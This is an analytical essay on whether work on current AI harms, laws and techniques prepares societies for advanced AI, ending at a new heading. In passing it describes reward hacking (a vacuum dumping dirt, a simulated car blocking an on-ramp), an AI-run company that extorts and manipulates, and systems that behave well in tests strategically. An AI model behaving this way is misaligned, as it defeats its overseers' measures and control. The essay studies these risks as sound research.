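# Whether near-term AI problems prepare societies for advanced AI

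## Near-term problems, long-term problems and the AGI threshold

People who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society commonly sort its problems into two groups. Near-term issues come from systems that are already in use or soon will be, such as biased risk scores in criminal courts, accidents with self-driving cars and loss of privacy. Long-term issues are those they expect to arise, or to become far larger, only when AI is much more capable, and the usual example is a loss of human control over AI systems. Many authors put the border between the groups, the AGI threshold, at the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

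A ministry that hires engineers to audit recruitment software is working on a near-term problem, and it may also be preparing for much more capable systems. Whether it is depends on transfer, which here means that a method, skill, law or institution made for current AI remains useful for much more capable AI. If transfer is common, the choice between near-term and long-term problems matters less than the dispute over it suggests. If transfer is rare, a society could handle every near-term problem well and still be unprepared for advanced AI.

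### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to two camps

The long-term worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to take control at some stage. It dates the first version of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good to 1959, though later authors cite the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, he added,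 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces many researchers' avoidance of general AI to the "AI winter", the slump that began when early forecasts of human-level machines failed. Most researchers turned to narrow AI, which handles one domain such as image recognition or medical diagnosis, while a minority kept working towards general systems. Many in the majority avoided the subject of general AI because, as the AI researcher Nils Nilsson put it, they feared for their respectability.

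In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of the field. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described separate subgroups on radical long-term outcomes, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely. The first subgroup suggested telling the public so and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", though the panellists still saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave. The shorter-term subgroup considered privacy and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI maliciously, although the chairs knew of no case of such malicious use. "Shorter-term" thus already covered future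 harms, as long as researchers could see how to begin work on them. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, drew the same contrast, recalling that the long-term team had explored "more speculative" outcomes.

In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no high urgency, but reported that about five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Baum attributes the change to this advance and to the attention raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and public warnings from several celebrities. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) then set out one research agenda for short-term issues and another for the case in which AI comes to surpass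 human performance in most cognitive tasks. The article first appeared in 2015 and was the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Both agendas have technical headings for verification, validity, security and control, but only the short-term one has headings for economics and law.

Critics objected to the new attention. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in 2016 that talk of an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) took her remark as typical of how badly many in the AI community received the focus on superintelligence. In the same year the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away does not merit attention, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it can. Prunkl and Whittlestone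 (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that Etzioni relied on a survey of when experts expected superhuman AI, whereas Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about timing than about how important and feasible it was to start work on the risks immediately.

By 2019, after several years of sometimes hostile argument, researchers were writing about the split itself. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two sets of issues, near-term and long-term, and two "seemingly separate" communities of researchers. They thought it was a mistake to see the issues as disconnected, because present-day policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes.

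### Presentists, futurists and Baum's regrouping

Baum named the two camps "futurists" and "presentists". Futurists claim that attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI, while presentists claim that it should go to existing and near-term AI. He concedes that this is a generalisation, since some experts accept both claims and a few may accept neither. He based his descriptions on reading, observation and dealings with both groups, so they are useful for understanding each outlook but don't show how many people hold it.

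People in each camp have different motives. Some futurists want to build human-level machines as a great intellectual achievement. Others argue that all lives count equally, including future lives, which may far outnumber present ones. On this view, anything that could change the whole course of civilisation outweighs nearly everything else, even at a low probability. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads these futurists to pass over racial bias in today's software, because its effects may not last. Some presentists regard speculation about distant machines as untestable and bad for the field's reputation, and have little interest in social effects of any kind. Others, including Crawford, care chiefly about the harm that current systems do.

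Baum proposes a different dividing line, between "intellectualists", who hold that people should develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who hold that people should develop it for its effects on society. An engineer absorbed in a better image classifier and a theorist absorbed in general intelligence would both be intellectualists, while Crawford and Bostrom would both be societalists. The proposal has some merit as a way to reduce tension. However, it does not settle which effects deserve priority, and Baum expects societalists to keep disagreeing about that. He also needs separate arguments to show that work on one group of issues helps with the other, because a shared interest in society's welfare does not establish this.

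### Brundage's definitions

All this assumes that one can tell near-term problems from long-term ones. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to do so in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), written for readers choosing a career. He says short-term policy deals with issues "society is grappling with today": liability for driverless cars, relatively small-scale displacement of workers, algorithmic bias and increasingly automated surveillance. Long-term policy covers problems that will first appear, or grow far larger, once AI is "much more advanced than it is today", especially if progress is rapid. His examples are safety risks and geopolitical instability from human-level or superintelligent AI.

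Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that the first definition goes by date and the second by capability. An issue can therefore satisfy both or neither. Automated surveillance can satisfy both, because it is an issue today and more capable AI could make it a much greater one. A problem that appears three years from now with slightly better systems satisfies neither. Another difficulty is that both definitions use the word "today", so an issue can move from the second category to the first merely because AI has improved and someone applies the same words in a later year.

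Brundage called the distinction "not very solid" and kept it as a preliminary aid. He wrote that long-term issues might arrive sooner than many expected, and that the worst economic effects of AI might take longer to appear than the safety problems. He thought most policy decisions about narrow AI would probably not have extremely long-lasting effects in themselves, but that people who worked on them would gain experience and some of the policy tools might be reusable. He still considered long-term work more important and more neglected, and estimated that it made up less than 10% of AI policy work.

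### How AGI became the dividing line

A definition based on capability needs a threshold, and most people use AGI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, describes AGI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. A translation program falls well short of that. A single system that could keep accounts, diagnose an illness and plan an experiment as well as people do, and learn other mental work as readily, would be a candidate. This definition is stricter than the one at the beginning, which requires only "most" tasks, so a system could meet the earlier definition without meeting this one.

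Four other terms recur in the debate.

- **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds human ability across intellectual work generally. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early example of the idea.
- **Transformative AI** is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it is general. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by such a transition, with the agricultural revolution as a second comparison. A system that did nothing except design medicines and materials, but did so well enough to remake whole industries, could qualify without being AGI.
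- **Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Russell and colleagues give the textbook case of a robot vacuum cleaner with the instruction to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. The instruction should have concerned the cleanliness of the floor.
- **Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. If a laboratory's system went from matching its engineers to far surpassing them within a month, that would be a fast takeoff; the same change over twenty years would be a slow one.

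The choice among these terms affects which AI systems get attention. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that AGI and similar notions imply that most concern should go to human-like or sufficiently general systems. Some researchers think generality deserves this focus. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Baum quotes, holds that creating and studying broadly intelligent systems is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrow ones.

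The White House report is an example of the AGI threshold shaping a policy argument. The National Science and Technology Council saw remarkable progress in narrow AI but a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and then judged that "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI" should have little influence on policy at the time. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the report as implicitly equating long-term concerns with AGI. That reading is fair, although the Council never states the equation and briefly mentions long-term social and ethical questions that ordinary advances in AI may raise. Once AGI stands for all long-term concerns, a forecast of when it will arrive seems to settle when anyone needs to address them. This overlooks the lasting effects of present systems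 and the effects of powerful systems that are not general.

The Council's second argument in the same passage does not depend on the forecast. The Council wrote that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It judged that the best way to build capacity for the longer-term risks was to attack existing security, privacy and safety risks while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. It also treated the speed of takeoff as open, since it found gradual growth past the human level a plausible alternative to an explosion. MIRI, an institute whose main concern was long-term risk, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and singled out the recommendation on longer-term research. The Council thus placed the threshold at AGI but argued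 that it should make little difference to policy, because work on existing risks would also prepare for later ones. It offered no evidence in the passage that this preparation would transfer.

### Three questions about transfer

"Capacity" is too broad to test, but Baum divides what might carry over into technical research, policy and social norms. His example of technical research is a 2016 paper on accidental harms from AI, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, considered its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term AI. On policy, Baum expects legal scholars and officials who learn about today's systems to be better placed to deal with later ones, and he thinks laws written in general terms can still apply after the technology changes. On norms, he expects that once it becomes common for AI researchers to care about social effects, the habit will persist, as the norms against slavery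 and racism have. This last point rests on analogy, and a norm within a profession under commercial pressure might not last as long.

Baum's division suggests three questions that evidence can address. The first is whether technical methods for testing, training or monitoring current systems still work on far more capable ones. The second is whether laws and institutions also remain effective as systems become more capable. The third is whether the public and governments learn from smaller failures in time to prevent larger ones, which extends his point about norms from AI researchers to everyone else.

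The answers can differ because they depend on different things. Technical transfer depends on how the systems and their capabilities change. Russell and colleagues give the example of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, which is useful for ordinary software but might not work for a system that repeatedly modifies itself. By a result that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot use formal methods in the obvious way to gain assurance about others like itself. This problem does not affect whether a regulator keeps its inspectors, legal powers and budget. Laws and institutions may fail for other reasons, such as a statute that defines the product it covers too narrowly or an agency that has no authority over the firms that matter. Learning from failures depends on whether they happen early enough, whether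 anyone notices them and traces them to their cause, and whether takeoff is slow enough to leave time for a response.

Mixed results are therefore quite possible. Engineers might have a test that works on very advanced systems in a country where no law requires anyone to run it. A minor accident might lead a parliament to set up a capable agency even though the engineers' remedy for that accident is useless a few years later. With a fast takeoff, governments might get no warning, even if the technical methods carried over well to advanced systems. Researchers can try a technical method on increasingly capable systems and see where it stops working, but for laws and public learning they have to rely more on the history of other technologies, whose similarity to AI is open to dispute.

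There are three competing views on whether work on present AI problems prepares societies for advanced AI. Proponents of the continuity view expect later problems to grow out of present ones, so that present work prepares for them. Proponents of the discontinuity view expect advanced AI to differ in kind, so that much present work will not transfer. On the third view, no single threshold, including AGI, separates near-term problems from long-term ones, because those terms combine several different dimensions. Whether present work transfers would then depend on the particular problem and capability.

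## The view that today's problems are early forms of later ones

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh state the continuity view in a two-page paper. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* invited it, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that ÓhÉigeartaigh directed. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover.) They argue that people who worry about the long term have a reason to follow present work, since it can shape long-term outcomes. People who work on privacy or bias could in turn use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency planning. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas make the separate proposal that the two communities also cooperate on policy.

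Only the first of these claims bears on transfer, and it is weaker than it may look, because a present policy can affect the long term by making it worse. For example, a lax rule on facial recognition might leave a later government with cameras everywhere and much better software to run them. To show that present work prepares a society for advanced AI, one has to explain how its benefits would carry over.

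### Four routes of transfer

There are at least four ways in which it might.

The same failure may come back at a larger scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again scores well on its measure while doing its job badly. A video site has a similar problem if its engineers train the recommendation software to maximise clicks because clicks are easy to count. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a much larger version, in which software runs an entire company and learns to maximise its profit. The software might sell cheaper goods, but it might also influence government policy, or extort and manipulate others. In each case, people train a system on something they can measure because they can't measure what they want. An engineer who has seen this go wrong on a video site knows what to look for in the automated company, though perhaps not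 how to fix the problem.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does, as an example of a method reused for later problems. Researchers first wanted interpretable models to address social risks. For example, a bank might need to know why its software refused someone a loan. Others now pursue mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, to address existential risks. Taylor and colleagues (2016) argue that any such method must still work on systems far more capable than today's, so it must not depend on the system failing to discover a fact or find a strategy. A hidden test fails this condition if a more capable model could find it.

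**Reuse of institutions and expertise.** Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, writes that the institutions for governing AGI are unlikely to arise "quickly or from nowhere". They might instead grow out of bodies that already deal with AI, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the international standards organisations. A standards committee that has spent ten years on medical software already has procedures, experienced staff and members who know one another, so it can take on a new kind of system sooner than a committee that has yet to be set up.

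**Lasting conditions.** Present choices also determine the conditions in which advanced AI will arrive, including how vulnerable a society is. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in which refrigerators and mirrors are online and poorly secured, so attackers can combine them into a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and use it to attack power grids. A security standard for refrigerators would make that attack harder without ever being applied to an AI system, which makes this route quite unlike the other three.

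### Christiano's argument from known techniques

How far failures recur and methods carry over depends on how closely advanced AI resembles present AI. Christiano argued in November 2016 that the resemblance might be very close. He described what he called "prosaic" AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would refine existing kinds of learning algorithm and run them with enough computing power. He put the chance that people would build AGI this way above 10%. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have given the same family of methods a 10–20% chance. A guess about the general approach therefore need not be hopeless, even decades in advance.

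The builders of such a system would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Christiano knew of no way to use this method to make a system carry out human wishes rather than maximise some easily calculated number. But he thought researchers could start on that problem at once, because the existing proposals depended only weakly on what people would learn while building AGI, such as the details of a network's architecture. Having the finished system might make researchers several times more efficient, he thought, but it would not take them from having no idea to having a solution.

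He also put a limit on how much ignorance of the details can slow alignment research. Suppose that each possible design of AGI calls for a completely different approach to alignment, and that the most likely design has probability *p*. Researchers who work only on that design have a chance *p* of working on the right one, so on average they do a fraction *p* of the useful work they would have done had they known the design from the beginning. Knowing it could therefore speed them up by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, ten years of work produce five years of useful work on average, and ignorance slows the researchers by at most a factor of two.

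The limit is reassuring only when *p* is fairly large. With a hundred equally likely designs, the factor is a hundred, and nobody can work on a design that nobody has thought of. The average also obscures the risk, since in the example there is an even chance that all ten years turn out to be useful or that none do. Christiano answered that the details most likely to matter are large-scale choices of architecture, of which there are not very many. He added that even AGI built on new ideas would probably use many familiar techniques and inherit their problems.

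Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that prosaic AGI was impossible to align and that a safe system would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that such claims are very hard to establish because they have to cover every method anyone might invent. He added that if the claim were true, strong evidence for it would be worth having, because AI developers would then know they had to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, still introduces a research agenda with the idea that future AGI may plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

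If Christiano is right, research on current techniques bears directly on AGI, but work on current harms may not. He recommends research such as studying how reinforcement learning goes wrong when the reward only roughly reflects what people want. Winning compensation for the victims of a biased credit score may do a lot of good, but it isn't that kind of research. He also wrote that no approach to alignment had reached the point where someone could simply implement it.

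### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

Some proponents of the continuity view see particular present problems as practice for later ones. Aguirre, writing for himself and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for the governance of AGI. The institute wanted a ban on lethal weapons that use AI to attack people, but not on purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles.

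Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons was supposed to teach two things about managing AGI, the more important being how rival states can agree on limits. An arms race is a natural development with both technologies, and both are likely to involve states and secrecy. The civilian bodies that deal with AI tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the conflicts of national interest that would dominate a race for AGI. Autonomous weapons seemed to Aguirre the easiest possible case for military powers to reach agreement on. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, few companies yet made money from the weapons, and 73% of respondents in a European poll supported a treaty, although he acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll.

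The other lesson was technical. The danger of AI weapons comes at first from their incompetence and later from their competence, and Aguirre expected the same of AI in general. He also pointed to a conflict that better engineering does not remove. A commander needs to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it too can exploit it. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable, and when opposing weapons meet, they may react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene.

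A commenter on the essay argued that if the aim is to learn how to develop AI safely, a ban wastes the chance to practise, and that nobody in this debate wants to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI. He doubted that the Ottawa Treaty against landmines had taught anyone much that would help with AGI. He thought agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier to reach, and predicted that autonomous weapons would become harder to limit as they became more useful in battle. Aguirre replied that non-lethal and defensive systems would still offer plenty of practice, and that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison than the landmine treaty. He questioned whether the other agreements would be easier to reach, since there was little popular or political will for a treaty on something like internet connectivity. He added that the point was to show that states can agree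 where military power is at stake. In a further exchange on the forum LessWrong, Aguirre rejected the suggestion that goodwill for treaties is limited, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier.

The diplomatic rehearsal over autonomous weapons has gone badly. In 2020, Aguirre already described the international negotiations as struggling to make headway. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell wrote that his efforts for a ban had taught him how hard it is to find an international consensus. Meanwhile, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), many advanced AI weapons were seeing their first real use in the war in Ukraine, and many nations were designing them for every branch of the military. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised swarms of cooperating machines within a few years. Not all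 of these are the anti-personnel weapons that Aguirre wanted to ban, but events have so far fitted the commenter's prediction better than Aguirre's hope for an easy win.

Diplomats and campaigners have presumably learned from this failed rehearsal. But Aguirre most wanted a precedent, and a failure to agree may set the wrong one. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI position on autonomous weapons* argues that the weapons themselves set a bad precedent, because once the world accepts that an algorithm may decide to kill, it becomes difficult to insist on human responsibility in courts and hospitals, or in the design of more powerful AI.

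Aguirre had reasons for a ban that did not depend on AGI. He estimated that small armed drones could kill for about $400 a victim, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths, and he feared that autonomous weapons would make wars between major powers more likely. His critic disputed the first point because cheap micro-drones fly only about 100 metres and most people in a city are indoors. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk*, also weigh the danger of swarms against the barriers and disincentives to using them. If Aguirre is right about either danger, a treaty would be worth the effort even if it did not help societies prepare for AGI.

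### Recommender systems as an alignment problem

The other proposed rehearsal concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on services such as YouTube, Netflix and the Facebook news feed. Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, observed that companies tune these systems to raise clicks and time spent, which are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. An aligned system would serve what users would want with more information and time to think. For example, it might show them once a month how they had divided their time between politics, sport and education, and let them set the division they prefer.

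Vendrov and Nixon listed several technical problems that aligned recommenders share with aligned AGI. Both have to withstand manipulation, which recommenders face daily from intelligence agencies and from firms that game search rankings. Both also have to work out what people value from what they say, make good use of limited human feedback, and explain themselves. Because recommenders have billions of users, researchers could try an idea and soon see whether it worked, which they cannot do with AGI because it does not exist. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for AGI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce it by about 1%. Combining the two figures, Vendrov and Nixon arrived at a 0.01–0.1% reduction in AI risk. They could imagine the share of the AGI problem solved being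 0.1% or 90%, and Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything.

They also saw that practising on recommenders could do harm. People who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand more decisions to AI, and the methods that made the recommenders behave well might stop working above some level of capability. People could also use the methods for other purposes, since software that can reduce a user's anger can also increase it.

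In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether there was a problem to solve, since he found the evidence that recommenders damage relationships or radicalise people very thin. In 2021 the authors added a note agreeing that this evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend on it. Shah also raised an objection that bears on the main argument. He wrote that anyone whose real aim is to align AGI should do whatever helps most with that, and he did not expect this to be work on recommenders. Another commenter feared that a quick fix suited only to recommenders would use up the opportunity to get a large industry working on a method that scales.

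An engineer who worked on the Netflix recommender raised the more basic question of what it would mean to measure alignment, and did not know the answer. People say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality shows about crime. Few rate what they watch, and hardly anyone uses the controls that companies provide. He asked what a company should conclude if it followed its users' stated wishes and more of them cancelled their subscriptions.

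Later work has mostly confirmed that measurement is the hard part. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) collected cases in which companies had changed real recommenders to promote values such as diversity, well-being and factual accuracy. The companies usually had people label examples, trained a classifier on the labels and used it to adjust the recommendations. This worked for a variety of issues, but companies dealt with them one at a time and seldom involved users. Stray and colleagues therefore turned to AI alignment research for better ways to learn what people value, whereas Vendrov and Nixon had promised that work on recommenders would help alignment research. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) took up the same framing, so Vendrov and Nixon's proposal did at least give researchers a shared problem to work on.

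It also seems doubtful that recommenders provide quick feedback. In the doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, Krauth argues that direct measurement and experiment are often infeasible with recommenders, and that it is hard to tell cause from effect when recommendations change the behaviour from which the system learns. The field has not changed direction either. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) report in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* that the vast majority of research still goes into more sophisticated models. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) dispute the usual justification for recommenders, that they benefit people by satisfying their preferences. If Khosrowi and Beck are right, it is unclear what an aligned recommender should aim at.

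These results are evidence that today's problems will recur, because the developers of a much more capable assistant will also have to decide whether to serve what people say they want, what they do, or what they would want on reflection. The results are much weaker evidence that today's methods can be reused. Researchers have learned in detail from recommenders why the problem is hard, but they haven't yet found a solution they could use elsewhere.

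### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh claims that present harms can themselves grow into an existential catastrophe. This is bolder than the earlier arguments, in which present work helps because someone uses it again later or because it leaves better conditions behind. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly, as in Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that converts everything, including people, into paperclips. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a trigger, which may be quite modest, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This could happen without any machine reaching AGI or seizing power.

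Her explanation comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one part and spreads to others, which can amplify it. For example, a small trading error can set off automated trades across a market. The system usually recovers, but each disturbance may leave it less able to absorb the next, and beyond a tipping point a small shock changes the whole system.

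She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. It starts from social harms that people already discuss and that each look manageable alone: manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and loss of trust, economic upheaval, and rights violations. Nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have disappeared, and false but convincing material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust what they hear start rioting, and governments busy with crises at home fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

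If a catastrophe might happen this way, it is misleading to separate social risks from existential ones, and action against disinformation or insecure devices reduces existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh does not conclude that such action would be enough. She recommends that bodies in each sector watch for accumulating damage, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also recommends that a central authority oversee the development of advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons.

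The likelihood of such a collapse is less clear. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic only partly supports her reply. It spread everywhere and disrupted economies, but societies recovered, and the same connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines. Her scenario also requires more than a worsening of today's harms, because its AI systems maintain and improve themselves and its botnets act with some independence. She presents it as a thought experiment, calls for simulations to test the hypothesis, and gives no probability. She sees "no inherent reason" to think it less plausible than the decisive scenario. That justifies studying it, but it does not show that ordinary harms are leading to a catastrophe. She also accepts that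 not every present harm would contribute to one. A biased hiring tool, for example, is unfair to the people it rejects whether or not it makes a society more fragile.

### Which routes depend on gradual progress

The continuity view matters to AI companies because it bears on whether they should release their systems. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to regard AGI as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world, but came to regard the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's reasoning that, if progress is discontinuous, one can only practise for the moment AGI arrives, which is why OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2. Because it now sees progress as continuous, the company reasons that the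 way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so it releases its systems step by step. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already said that the company deploys weaker versions to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asks what "continuous" means here, and objects that OpenAI's plan rests on assumptions the company has not proved. The word does need defining, because it can mean either that successive systems closely resemble one another or that they arrive far enough apart for people to react. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a report on AGI safety, distinguishes the two. The report assumes that capabilities will not jump as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly, but allows that AI could speed up AI research so much that developers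 would have very little time to notice a problem and respond.

Today's problems can prepare societies for later ones only if a failure appears in a weaker system before it appears in a dangerous one, and someone has time to act on the warning. If a thousand small steps take place within a month, the warning may come too late even if each system closely resembles the last.

Whether methods developed now will work on later systems depends mainly on how closely those systems resemble current ones. An interpretability tool that is ready before a sudden advance will be just as useful afterward, provided that the new system works in much the same way and the tool meets Taylor and colleagues' condition. Christiano's argument therefore requires that AGI use familiar techniques, but not that progress be slow, since those techniques might produce AGI quickly.

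An agency can't hire inspectors or win new legal powers in a few weeks, so fast AI progress makes it more important to have one in advance. But an agency also improves by dealing with a series of slightly harder cases, and it would miss that practice if progress were fast. Aguirre's argument relies on the need to set up agencies early, while OpenAI's policy of gradual release relies on the benefit of practice.

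The effects of lasting conditions, such as how secure infrastructure is, depend least on AI progressing gradually. A power grid that engineers secured in 2026 is harder to attack in 2035 whether AI has advanced slowly or all at once, although a sufficiently capable attacker may still get through. Accumulated harm depends most on gradual progress, because disruptions take years to wear a society down, and a superintelligent system that appeared suddenly could cause a decisive catastrophe long before then. Even so, a country whose people had lost trust in government and whose infrastructure was insecure would be less able to deal with that system.

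## The view that advanced AI brings problems current work cannot reach

People who hold the discontinuity view have three reasons for expecting much present work not to transfer. First, AI systems may change in kind as they grow, so that the most serious failures of a large system never show up in a small one. Second, engineers may replace the underlying technology, and its problems and remedies may disappear with it. Third, a capable enough system may act strategically, so that good behaviour in tests proves little and nobody can undo its first serious failure. Writers often treat these reasons as a single argument, although each could be right while the others are wrong. For example, AI systems might learn to deceive even if the underlying technology stays the same.

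### Changes in kind from changes in scale

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made the argument from scale in a 2022 series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can produce a change in quality. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Other changes are gradual. In small populations nearly everyone had to farm or hunt, and specialised trades developed as populations grew. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any new quality that comes from greater quantity and "phase transition" only for sudden changes.

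Steinhardt thought AI had already gone through several changes of this kind. Neural networks do worse than simpler algorithms when data and computing power are scarce, and far better when both are plentiful. Machine translation researchers had spent years refining phrase-by-phrase systems with hand-designed features, and neural translation made most of that work useless. Later, OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it in their input, although nobody had trained them to do so. Steinhardt put four such changes at about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often. Four dates are weak evidence for this, and he admitted that his list probably favoured recent and striking cases.

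The worry for safety is that a failure may not appear in any system small enough to study easily. Steinhardt's talk *Aligning Massive Models* gives the example of a simulated car merging onto a highway, which developers reward for raising the traffic's mean speed. With a small neural network in control, the car learns to time its merge so that other cars don't have to brake, and with a somewhat larger network it does this more smoothly. Beyond a certain size, the network makes the car block the on-ramp. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen behavior improve with size and expected it to keep improving.

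The example also shows a limit to the argument. Blocking the on-ramp was new behaviour for that system, but it was the same kind of failure as the vacuum cleaner dumping dirt to collect it again. An engineer who knew about the vacuum cleaner could not have predicted the model size at which the blocking would start, but would have had good reason to check for this kind of failure at every size.

In the same series, however, Steinhardt argued that empirical findings often generalise "surprisingly far", including across phase transitions. His best case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a neural network misreads it. Networks have changed a great deal since researchers discovered these in 2013, but Steinhardt knew of no neural network that was immune, and the main partial remedy, training the network on such inputs, was the same everywhere. He also pointed to the "phage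 group", biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest organisms available. Some of their colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex life. But the group's work helped to found molecular biology, and much of what biologists later learned from bacteria about how genes switch on and off also held for humans.

A reader objected that biologists already knew much about humans when they chose to study bacteria. Alien scientists who had only seen *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by dividing in two. The objection seems right, because AI safety researchers are closer to the aliens' position. Steinhardt accepted that why a finding generalises is often obvious only in hindsight. If so, present research may well transfer, but nobody can say with much confidence which parts will.

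### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

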